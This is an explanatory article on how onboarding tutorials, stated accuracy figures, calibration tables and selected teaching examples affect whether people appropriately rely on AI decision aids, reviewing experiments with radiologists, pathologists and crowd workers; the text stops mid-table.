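# Onboarding tutorials and calibration training before people use AI decision aids

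## What users need to know about an AI before they rely on it

An AI decision aid is a system that recommends an answer on a case while a person makes the final decision. Such aids help doctors read scans, lenders judge loan applications and judges estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A general-purpose chatbot is also a decision aid when someone asks it about a case and then has to decide what to do. Onboarding is the instruction or practice that people get before they use a particular aid for real decisions. It can be as short as one sentence on how often the AI is right, or as long as a course of exercises on cases the AI gets wrong. Some onboarding covers menus and keyboard shortcuts, but researchers are concerned with the part that teaches people when to accept or reject the AI's answer.

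Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* gives the example of a radiologist who uses an AI model to help her look for pneumonia in X-rays. Suppose the model marks an image as pneumonia and she thinks the lungs are clear. She has to decide which answer goes into the patient's record. If a colleague had given the second opinion, she would know what he is good at and whether he tends to be cautious, but she knows none of this about a newly installed model. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists about an assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer, and the pathologists also compared it with colleagues. As well as the reasons behind a single output, they wanted to know at the start the assistant's known strengths and limitations, its point of view and what its designers had optimised it for.

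### Reliance, beliefs and results

Reliance means adopting the AI's answer as one's own. Over-reliance is adopting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan as clear, but the AI's answer is pneumonia. She over-relies if she changes her report to "pneumonia" and the patient is healthy, and she under-relies if she keeps it as "clear" and the patient is ill.

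All three terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Somebody who distrusts a system may also have to use it anyway. A high trust score after a tutorial is therefore weak evidence that the tutorial helped.

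Reliance is hard to measure when the person and the AI agree. If a radiologist and an AI program both diagnose pneumonia, her final answer doesn't show whether the program influenced her. Most researchers therefore collect the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. When the two answers differ, researchers can see whether the person switches to the AI's.

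A mental model is a user's set of beliefs about when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, turn it into a formal rule for deferring to the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compare it with the AI's "error boundary", which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A user can overestimate or underestimate the range of cases the AI gets wrong. If an AI misreads blurred X-rays of children, for example, a radiologist who ignores it on every blurred X-ray will lose good advice about adults. A radiologist who ignores it only on blurred X-rays of infants will accept bad advice about older children.

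Two measures show whether onboarding has worked. Team accuracy is the share of correct final decisions that the person makes with the AI's help. Error anticipation is how well the user predicts, case by case, whether the AI will be right or wrong. One can be high without the other. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) observe in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that a user may see that the AI is about to fail and still be unable to solve the problem alone. Error anticipation is then high, but team accuracy does not change. Conversely, where the AI is much better than the person, a user who has learned only to accept its answers will score well on team accuracy while understanding nothing about its mistakes.

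### Four things a user can learn

The simplest lesson is the AI's overall accuracy: this program is right on so many X-rays out of a hundred.

Many AI systems attach a confidence figure to their answers. In a more detailed lesson, users can learn from a calibration table how often the AI is right when it reports, say, 60% or 95% confidence.

Overall accuracy can also be broken down by region. A region is a group of similar cases, such as X-rays from one kind of machine, on which the AI's accuracy, or its advantage over the person, is roughly constant. A failure pattern is a description of what the cases have in common in a region where the AI is often wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses "behavior descriptions" to mean statements of how well or badly an AI performs on subgroups of cases.

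The last thing users need to know is how AI systems work in general. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from the team's own assistant for grading prostate cancer. The model had learned to link visual patterns to doctors' labels without being explicitly taught biology, so it would sometimes divide a single gland down the middle and mark one half as cancerous, which no pathologist would do. A user who knows how the model learned will be less confused by such an error, but will not know from this alone which biopsies the model tends to grade wrongly.

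The four kinds are not equally useful. Suppose, for example, that cases come in two equally common types, A and B. The AI is right on 90% of type A and 60% of type B, while the person is right on 75% of both.

| What the user does | Right on type A | Right on type B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never follows the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the AI only on type A | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
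| Follows the AI only on type B | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

A user who knows only the AI's overall accuracy knows that it is right 75% of the time, as often as she is, so she has no reason to prefer either answer when they disagree. Knowing the AI's accuracy by region raises the accuracy of her final decisions by 7.5 percentage points, while believing the reverse of the truth about the regions lowers it by the same amount.

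The example also shows that changing only how often a user follows the AI does not change her accuracy. Assume that the answers are yes or no and that, within each type, the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The two then disagree on 30% of type A cases and 45% of type B cases, and a user who follows the AI only on type A sides with it in 40% of all disagreements. A user who sided with it equally often, but at random, would stay at 75% accuracy. The same is true at any other rate, because the AI is right in exactly half of all disagreements. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom reliance loss, and the loss from following it on the wrong cases discrimination loss.

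Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of over-reliance, and the example supports them. A user who follows the best rule in the table will still adopt a wrong answer on one type A case in ten. Under the definition above, she has over-relied, even though she had no better choice given what she knew. Guo and colleagues would rather compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The usual definition remains common because it makes over-reliance easy to count, but some over-reliance will remain after even the best teaching, so a count above zero doesn't mean the teaching failed.

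A rise in overall accuracy can do harm. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who works with an AI that predicts, with 95% accuracy, whether patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor's rule now leads her to accept wrong advice about some of them.

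Users can sometimes decide when to rely on an AI from its reported confidence alone. If the AI in the example reported 90% confidence on every type A case and 60% on every type B case, a user who knew her own accuracy was 75% would need no other information. But if the AI reported 75% on every case, its confidence would still match its overall accuracy and would not help her choose. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that each party's stated probabilities are accurate on average, so that of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. Under this assumption, if a fixed rule for combining the two probabilities into a decision is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party, it must in effect always defer to the same party, except where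 the other is completely certain. This is because a confidence figure of 95% can be accurate across all the cases that receive it but far off among those where the other party disagrees. Doing better requires knowing how the two parties' errors are related, which takes data on both.

Cai and colleagues found in *Onboarding Materials* that standard performance figures did not help pathologists form a strategy for using an AI assistant, partly because the pathologists did not know how their own accuracy varied across the same kinds of case. They could use advice that started from their own first impression. The onboarding material told them that if they were unsure between the two lowest grades of cancer and the assistant chose the lower one, they should consider its suggestion carefully, since pathologists tend to grade such cases too high. This advice addresses a specific kind of case and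 describes pathologists as well as the AI. In their feedback after the study, participants picked it out as the most useful part of the material.

### The argument for training

Such knowledge would be valuable, but teaching it may not work. The case for onboarding depends on five premises, and if any of them is false, training will not improve decisions.

1. Untrained users have wrong beliefs about the AI.
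2. The AI's errors form patterns that a person can recognise.
3. Teaching corrects the beliefs.
4. Corrected beliefs change decisions.
5. The user has something better to do when not following the AI.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people working with AI have had disappointing results partly because they hold wrong beliefs about it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes one such belief, which is that an AI's different abilities are correlated. A user who believed this and had seen the AI do well on one type of task would follow its advice on another. If untrained users could already predict the AI's errors about as well as anyone can, that would refute the explanation that wrong beliefs cause the poor results.

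Whether users can recognise patterns in an AI's errors depends on the AI and on what they can see. Bansal and colleagues argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that an error boundary is easier to learn when it is simple and when it separates errors from successes cleanly. "Wrong on young patients with low blood pressure" is easier to remember than a rule that also includes old patients with high blood pressure. The rule is also easier to learn if the AI always fails on that group than if it fails nine times in ten. Some boundaries look random only because the AI has information the user lacks, so cases with different inputs to the model look identical to the user.

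Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the AI's errors that fall within the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within it divided by the number of right ones. Type B in the example has a coverage of 80% and an error ratio of about 0.67, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5 they use in their own analysis. The second premise fails if the errors are scattered across so many kinds of case that no group a person could recognise has both a sizable share of the errors and a raised error rate.

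Testing the third premise fairly requires a practice-only control group, which does the same task for the same time but is taught nothing about the AI. This control is needed because people who work through cases and see the outcomes learn something about the AI even without being taught. If taught users anticipate errors no better than the control group, the teaching has not corrected anything.

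Even a user with accurate beliefs about an AI may not act on them. Checking the AI's answer takes effort, and a tired radiologist may accept a reading she has good reason to doubt. Guo and colleagues distinguish this problem from ignorance because the remedies differ. A user who misjudges how often the AI is right may only need to be told the figure, while one who knows it and still chooses badly may need better incentives or an interface that makes her stop and think. If a tutorial helped users anticipate the AI's errors but didn't change their final decisions, that would be evidence against the fourth premise.

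The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook because it concerns the person's own skill, which no lesson about the AI can supply. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions in which any answer the person and the AI agree on becomes the final one. Together they are more accurate than either alone if and only if the person is right more than half the time when she overrides the AI, and the AI is right more than half the time when she yields to it. The user who follows the AI only on type A meets both conditions if her mistakes are independent of the AI's, because she is then right in two-thirds of her overrides and the AI is right in three-quarters of the disagreements where she yields.

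The premise would be false if users overrode the AI only where it is weak and did no better than it would have done. If the person in the example were right on only 55% of type B cases, with the other numbers unchanged, a tutorial could still accurately describe the AI as much weaker on type B than on type A. But a user who responded by ignoring the AI on type B would be right on 72.5% of all cases, compared with 75% if she had followed it everywhere.

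## Telling users the AI's accuracy

The quickest form of onboarding is to tell users how often the AI is right. Developers usually measure this on held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the model. If the AI is right on 780 of 1,000 held-out X-rays, its stated accuracy is 78%. This figure may not hold for a user's own cases, which can come from different machines or kinds of patients.

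Developers can report the AI's accuracy as one overall figure, as figures by subgroup or as a calibration table. Users can use subgroup figures or a calibration table to decide which answers to doubt, as long as they can see which subgroup or confidence level a case belongs to. An overall figure doesn't help with this because it is the same for every case.

### Calibration tables

To build a calibration table, a developer runs the AI on the held-out cases and records its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right. The developer then groups the cases by confidence and calculates the share of right answers in each group. Suppose an AI reports three levels of confidence, with the same number of cases at each level. Two users, Anna and Ben, are each right on 75% of all the cases when they work alone.

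| Confidence the AI reports | AI is right | Anna is right | Ben is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 93% |

Anna should follow the AI only when it reports 95% confidence. Without the calibration table, she would also follow it at the middle level, because its reported 80% looks better than her own 75%, but the AI is right only 70% of the time at that level. With the table, she gets 80% of all cases right, compared with 78.3% if she took the reported confidence at face value.

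The cases that are hard for Ben are also hard for the AI. He should follow it only when it reports 60%, because that is the only level at which it is more accurate than he is. With this rule, he will be right on 76% of cases. If he used Anna's rule, he would be right on 74%, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Users therefore need to know their own accuracy at each level as well as having a calibration table, and their overall accuracy is not a safe substitute.

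Few people know their own accuracy in such detail. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that people whose self-confidence matched their accuracy relied on the AI more appropriately. The researchers tried three ways of correcting self-confidence: asking people to consider the opposite answer, asking them to treat their answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results.

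A calibration table also needs enough cases behind each row. Suppose a row is based on 40 cases and the AI got 32 (80%) right. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 12 percentage points either way, so the AI's true accuracy at that level could plausibly be from 68% to 92%. A developer would need over 300 cases in the middle row alone to be reasonably sure that the AI, at 70%, is really less accurate than Anna, at 75%, even if Anna knew her own accuracy exactly. Dividing the same cases into more levels makes the estimate in each row less certain.

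Very few experiments show people a full calibration table before they start. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) comes closest. Before a round of tasks, the researchers told some participants whether their AI's confidence matched its accuracy. People with an "unconfident" AI read that it might report 70% confidence and yet be right 90% of the time, while people with a well-calibrated AI read that it might report 80% confidence and be right 80% of the time. Each group saw a single illustration, not measured accuracy at each confidence level. The same participants also got feedback on individual tasks and on the AI's overall accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the statement's effect.

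In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants had to learn what the AI's confidence meant from feedback alone. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so an overall accuracy figure would not have helped them. In one condition its confidence was reversed, so high confidence was a sign of a wrong answer. Participants could have seen this immediately from a calibration table, but no group received one. It is still largely unknown whether people would use such a table well or learn faster from it than from feedback.

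### How people respond to an overall figure

Researchers have studied the single overall accuracy figure much more. Their experiments give clearer evidence that people respond to this figure than that it improves their decisions. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants read a profile, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy. Others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%,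 and saw the figure again with every prediction. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases, and used 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions, so participants saw the same advice and only what they were told about its accuracy differed.

Over the first 20 dates, participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those told 60% or 70% or given no figure. Switching differed little between the 60% and 70% groups, or between the 90% and 95% groups. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation between people in how often they switched. Offering some participants 10 cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model.

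Stating the AI's accuracy had a larger effect on a task that people did very poorly on their own. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Those who saw the AI's answers were right 61.9% of the time. Those who were also accurately told with each answer that the AI was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time.

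Lai and Tan gave other groups false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50%. With two possible answers, an AI that is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing, but people who saw that figure followed the AI more often, and scored higher, than people who saw its answers without a figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times". People who saw this wording followed the AI about 10 percentage points less often than those who saw only the percentage, and they scored no higher than those who saw no figure.

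Even a false accuracy figure that should have discouraged participants from following the AI made them follow it more often. This raised their scores because the AI was much better at the task than they were. The one sign of better judgement was that people who saw the true figure of 87% followed the AI significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The difference was not significant for people who saw only the AI's answers.

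He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found no benefit from telling people the AI's accuracy. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, some also read that it was 75% accurate, and the rest read both that figure and a comparison, such as that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast. Adding the figure did not change how often people followed the AI. Final decisions were right 54% of the time with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure, and 48% with the figure and a comparison. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%.

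He and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people who worked without the AI were right on only 43% of the loan applications, but participants in the main experiment had no indication that they were likely to do so badly. This explanation is plausible, though the researchers did not measure what participants thought of their own skill. Lai and Tan did ask their participants, and about 40% underestimated their score while about 18% overestimated it. Overconfidence may explain the loan result, but people do not overestimate themselves as a general rule.

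The size of the stated figure may also matter. He and colleagues point out that Yin and colleagues found no effect for 60% or 70% either. Even when told the model was 90% or 95% accurate, people in the dating experiment agreed with it on only about 80% of dates, compared with about 75% when they read a lower figure or none. But low figures did increase reliance in Lai and Tan's experiment, so there is no fixed level a figure must exceed to have this effect. The experiments differed in their tasks, wording and participants' own skill, and the results do not show which difference was responsible.

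The harm from the comparisons is harder to explain. The researchers had expected a familiar comparison to make 75% easier to grasp, and participants who knew the subject of the comparison said they found it more useful. In a follow-up, 248 people each worked with all three comparisons, which were to the weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine and the punctuality of French trains. They knew far less about French trains than the other two subjects, yet they followed the AI about equally often in each case. He and colleagues suspect that the comparisons reminded people that the AI could be wrong, but not that they were more likely to be wrong themselves. The study does not confirm this, because people who read a comparison did not follow the AI significantly less often than those who did not.

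All three teams displayed the accuracy figure beside the AI's answers throughout the task. The effect may be smaller when users read the figure only once, during onboarding, and then have to remember it.

### When experience differs from the stated figure

Users soon start to form their own impression of how accurate the AI is. To test the effect of this, Yin and colleagues stopped participants after 20 dates and told them how many they and the model had each got right. The model always got 80% right. Stated accuracy still affected how often people switched to the model's answer over the next 20 dates, but it now explained only 1.4% of the variation between participants.

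People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate had now seen it do worse than that, yet they agreed with it more often than before. Yin and colleagues think this is because people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model over the first 20 dates, so the feedback gave nearly everyone a reason to rely on it more. The researchers therefore suggest that people try a task alone before using an AI for it, to find out how good they are at it.

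Two more experiments varied the model's actual performance. In one, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Among people who saw it score 100%, those told its accuracy was 90% still followed it more than those told 60%. Among people who saw it score 55%, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect. In the other, with 1,042 people, seeing a higher score led people to follow the model more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also had some effect here, even after a score of 55%, probably because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

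People relied more on a model that had outperformed them, with one exception. When the stated accuracy was 90% but the model then scored 55%, people who had scored below 55% themselves did not follow it significantly more afterwards. The gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have cancelled out the effect of seeing the model do better than they did. If so, a developer who overstates an AI's accuracy risks making users rely on it less, even when it could still help them.

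How much weight users should give their own experience with an AI depends partly on whether their cases resemble the held-out cases used to measure its accuracy. A score of 80% on 20 cases has a margin of error of almost 18 percentage points either way, whereas a score of 90% on 500 held-out cases has a margin of less than 3. The 500 cases are therefore the better guide if the two sets are similar, but the user's 20 may be better if the stated accuracy describes a different kind of case. Onboarding could help by telling users where the held-out cases came from and how many new cases they should see before revising their opinion of the AI.

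Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. Participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and it was then right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates. When the model was right on 55%, participants who had read that it was 90% accurate switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often over those dates than those who had read 60%. Once participants had seen the model's score, that score affected switching most. A high observed score increased switching by 0.75 standard deviations, and a high stated accuracy increased it by 0.19.

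Participants shown higher confidence scores for the same predictions rated the model's answers as more likely to be right, by about 7 percentage points in the group whose model scored 55%, but they did not reliably follow it more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's own estimate. A calibration table might help because it replaces that estimate with a count of how often the model was right. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, though, because each participant saw a model whose confidence was either always between 50% and 80% or always between 80% and 100%. It therefore compared more and less confident models, and did not test whether people rely more on the answers in which a single model is most confident.

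### Subgroup figures and the human-AI card

The 21 pathologists in *Hello AI* wanted more than an accuracy figure for an AI assistant. They also wanted to know what its designers had optimised it for. Two systems can each be wrong on ten biopsies in a hundred, for example, while one misses ten cancers and the other raises ten false alarms. A pathologist would need to check the first system's negative results and the second system's positive ones. If she knew that a system's designers had mainly tried to avoid missed cancers, she could guess that most of its mistakes would be false alarms.

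Interviews can show what experts want to know, but not whether knowing it would improve their diagnoses. As the previous section described, Cai and colleagues later found that standard performance figures did not help pathologists form a strategy for using an assistant.

Mozannar and colleagues turned the idea into a "human-AI card", a one-page summary that users read before they start. They based it on the pathologists' requests and on model cards, which are fact sheets that developers publish about their models. The card describes what the AI takes in and puts out, where its training data came from and what its developers trained it to do. It then gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, followed by accuracy on subgroups where the AI does unusually well or badly. The team wrote one for a task in which people had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic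 light. According to this card, the AI was right 78% of the time and people 72% of the time. It also gave these figures for particular kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast weather | 75% |

The largest differences are hard to use directly, because a user who knew that a photograph contained one to four traffic lights would not need the AI. But she can still learn from the figures that the AI misses lights more often than it reports ones that aren't there. Suppose 100 photographs contain one to four lights and another 100 contain none. The AI will report a light in 62 of the first group and 14 of the second, so it will be right in 62 of the 76 cases (82%) where it reports a light. It will report no light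 in 38 of the first group and 86 of the second, so it will be right in 86 of those 124 cases (69%). The card did not give these two percentages, so users had to work them out themselves. A user who took 72% as her own accuracy would have some reason to accept the AI's answer when it reports a light and to look again when it reports none.

Users can judge more easily whether a blurred photograph contains cars or was taken in daylight. But the card gave only the AI's accuracy for each kind of image, and users also need to know how well people do on that kind. If photographs without cars are easy for everyone, the AI's 83% accuracy on them is no reason to prefer its answer.

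Every participant received the card, so the experiment did not test the card's own effect. People who had the card but no further teaching were right on 77.2% of photographs with the AI's help, compared with 79.0% for the AI alone and 78.5% for people working alone. The card had therefore understated people's accuracy by more than six points, and made the AI look clearly better than people when the two were about equal. Even so, people with only the card pressed the button to use the AI's answer on just 16.5% of photographs.

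The team also gave a card to people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. People answered 52.8% of questions correctly alone and 75.0% with the AI, which got 72.9% right by itself. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the card may have helped users do as well as the AI. The model's explanations may also have helped, since some stated that it did not know the answer. The team then used the card to introduce lessons on specific rules about when to rely on the AI.

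### An accuracy figure combined with ratings of each case

Most experiments on stated accuracy used members of the public and fairly simple prediction models. A trial in Lahore in June 2026 tested 72 physicians with a much more capable system, ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians, who had all had general training in AI, worked through six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients), and the AI's advice contained errors in three. Physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they received both the AI's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a rating of its advice on each case.

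The trial can't show how much of this gain came from the accuracy figure, because the physicians received the figure and the ratings together. The ratings are the more likely cause, because a rating that differs from case to case can help a physician find the three vignettes with errors, while a benchmark figure is the same for all six. The figure may even have reduced the benefit of the ratings. If a high benchmark score made physicians more willing to follow the AI, it would have helped them on the three vignettes with sound advice and harmed them on the other three. The figure may also have made them pay more attention to the ratings, in which case neither would have worked as well alone. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare physicians given only the figure, only the ratings, both, or neither.

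## Teaching with selected examples

Onboarding can show people a few real cases, each with the AI's answer and the correct one, so that they can recognise similar cases later. This helps when a subgroup of cases is too hard to describe for an accuracy figure to be much use. For example, a radiologist may recognise a hazy texture in an X-ray that no one could define for her in a sentence. If she answers each case before seeing these answers, she also finds out whether she gets that kind of case right herself.

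Teaching with selected examples works only if users generalise from each example to the right set of other cases. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. The researchers trained a statistical model on 18,972 such responses to predict when people would revise. Its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One example seems to affect beliefs only about related cases, and people seem to learn more from a mistake than from a success.

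People can also generalise to the wrong cases. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer ended up in after some players swapped places, then failed on an almost identical question. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right. Current models are far more capable, but the problem could arise with any AI that fails on questions people think are similar to ones it gets right. Tutorial designers have to find examples from which people will draw true conclusions.

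### Choosing examples by their effect on decisions

In their 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They start with a simple mathematical model of the user. She has a prior rule for when to defer to the AI, such as deferring whenever she thinks her own chance of error is above some threshold. Each example she studies adds a local rule, either "defer on cases like this" or "don't defer on cases like this". The example's radius sets how similar a new case must be for the rule to apply. If a new case falls within the radius of several examples, a vote weighted by similarity decides whether she defers. If it falls within none, she uses her prior rule.

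The idea comes from research in cognitive science suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. The model also assumes that the user's skill at the task stays fixed, so the only thing she learns is when to defer to the AI.

To choose the examples, a designer needs a set of held-out cases, an estimate of how often the user is wrong on each kind of case, and a measure of how similar two cases are. The algorithm first works out whether the user or the AI is the better choice on each case. Then it tries every case as an example, with every possible radius, and keeps the combination that most reduces the user's number of wrong final decisions. It repeats this step until the tutorial is full. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the largest immediate gain at each step.

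Suppose, for example, that a radiologist and an AI disagree about twelve X-rays, and that similarity depends only on the patient's age.

| Patients' ages | Who is right |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8, 11 | AI |
| 20, 28 | Radiologist |
| 35, 41 | AI |
| 46, 55, 63 | Radiologist |
| 70 | AI |

Her prior rule is never to defer, so she gets seven of the twelve wrong. The best first example is one of the children, say the 8-year-old, with a radius of just under 12 years. It covers all four children but not the 20-year-old, so her mistakes fall from seven to three. The second example is the 35-year-old, with a radius of just under seven years, which also covers the 41-year-old. The 41-year-old would be a worse choice because the AI is wrong about the 46-year-old, who is only five years older, and a radius small enough to exclude the 46-year-old would not reach the 35-year-old. After the second example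 she makes one mistake, and adding the 70-year-old as a third example corrects it.

The X-ray of the 55-year-old would be useless as an example, however typical it was, because the radiologist already ignores the AI there. A radiologist who began by deferring to the AI on every case would need different examples. She would make five mistakes at first, and the X-rays of the 55-year-old and the 20-year-old would be enough to correct them all. The best examples therefore depend on the user as well as the AI.

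The designer can also decide how consistent each lesson must be. In this illustration, every case within the radius calls for the same action. A looser setting would allow the simpler lesson "defer on anyone under 45", which corrects six mistakes but causes two new ones, on the 20- and 28-year-olds. Its net gain is four, the same as for the lesson about children.

### How close the greedy choice comes to the best one

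A greedy algorithm can miss the best combination of lessons. Suppose there are six mistakes to correct and room for two lessons. Lesson A corrects mistakes 2, 3, 4 and 5, lesson B corrects 1, 2 and 3, and lesson C corrects 4, 5 and 6. The greedy algorithm picks A first because it corrects the most, and adding either B or C then brings the total to five. Lessons B and C together would have corrected all six.

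Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let L(∅) be the user's loss with her prior rule alone, L(D*) her loss after the best possible set of m examples, and L(D_m) her loss after the m examples that the greedy algorithm picks. Then

L(D_m) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D*) + (1/e) L(∅),

where e is about 2.718, so the two weights are about 0.63 and 0.37. In other words, the greedy examples remove at least 63% of the mistakes that the best set would remove. If a user makes 100 mistakes without teaching and the best nine examples would leave her with 20, the nine greedy examples will leave her with at most 49.

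The proof depends on diminishing returns. A lesson corrects the mistakes within its radius, and a mistake already corrected cannot count again, so an example never removes more mistakes when added later than when added sooner. At any step, there is a gap between the number of mistakes removed so far and the number the best set of m examples would remove. Adding all m of those examples would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/m of it. The greedy algorithm picks an example that closes at least as much. After m steps, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/m)^m of its original size, which is less than 1/e.

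The guarantee assumes that each lesson is correct for every case within its radius, and that the user adopts exactly the radius the algorithm selected. Nobody can observe the radius a real person adopts. The theorem therefore describes an idealised learner, and only an experiment can show whether people learn this way.

A generalised version of the problem is to find the smallest set of examples that brings the loss on a separate set of cases down to a target. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. Their proof shows that a solution would also solve set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few groups as possible. It does not establish how hard the original problem is.

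The team also tested the algorithm on simulated users whose learning matched the model's assumptions. In one simulation, the user was more accurate than the AI but deferred too often. Without teaching, she was 16.7 percentage points less accurate than if she had always picked the better party. Thirty selected examples reduced this gap to 6.4 points. The gap was 13.5 points when the algorithm had no information about where the user made mistakes, so most of the benefit depended on that information. Running the algorithm without her prior rule made little difference.

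Another simulation used small photographs of ten kinds of object. The simulated user recognised six kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. Four selected examples raised the user's accuracy with the AI from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random examples raised it to 95.3%. With 14 examples, a standard method that picks typical cases did as well as the algorithm. Careful selection may therefore matter most when a tutorial has room for only a few examples.

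### The 2021 experiment

For their experiment with real people, Mozannar and colleagues used questions about passages from Wikipedia. They first looked for patterns in the errors of one of the best models then available for this task, but found only a few small regions where it did badly. None of the 15 topics they examined had a significantly different score from the others. This gives reason for caution about the second premise in the argument for training, that an AI's errors form patterns people can recognise.

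The team therefore simulated an AI. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as plants, politics and films, and randomly set the AI to be always right or always wrong on each one. This let them check whether users had learned the correct lesson, but it made the AI's errors far more regular than those of most real systems.

Users worked through nine teaching examples, each in four steps:

1. **Answer.** The user reads the passage and either answers the question or presses a button to let the AI answer. She can't see the AI's answer first.
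2. **Feedback.** She sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have deferred.
3. **Contrasting examples.** She sees two more cases, one just inside the example's radius and one just outside it, which call for opposite actions. In the X-ray illustration, these would be the 3-year-old and the 20-year-old. The screen also highlights influential words in both cases and lists the ten most influential words in the region.
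4. **Rule.** She writes a sentence saying what the cases in the region have in common and whether to rely on the AI there.

MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* gives the example of a question about which of two plants is native to more continents. The user might then see the AI fail on a question about fruit and succeed on one about geology, and write that the AI is not good at predicting flowers.

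The researchers recruited 150 crowd workers and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. The first group received the full teaching. The second group received 18 examples chosen with LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced a model's answer. This group solved nine of the examples with feedback and wrote lessons, then read the other nine. They did not see contrasting examples or the list of words for each region. The third group had no teaching, but could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding whether to use it.

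Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. The taught users could see the rules they had written, but not the AI's answers. The researchers scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

| | Selected examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
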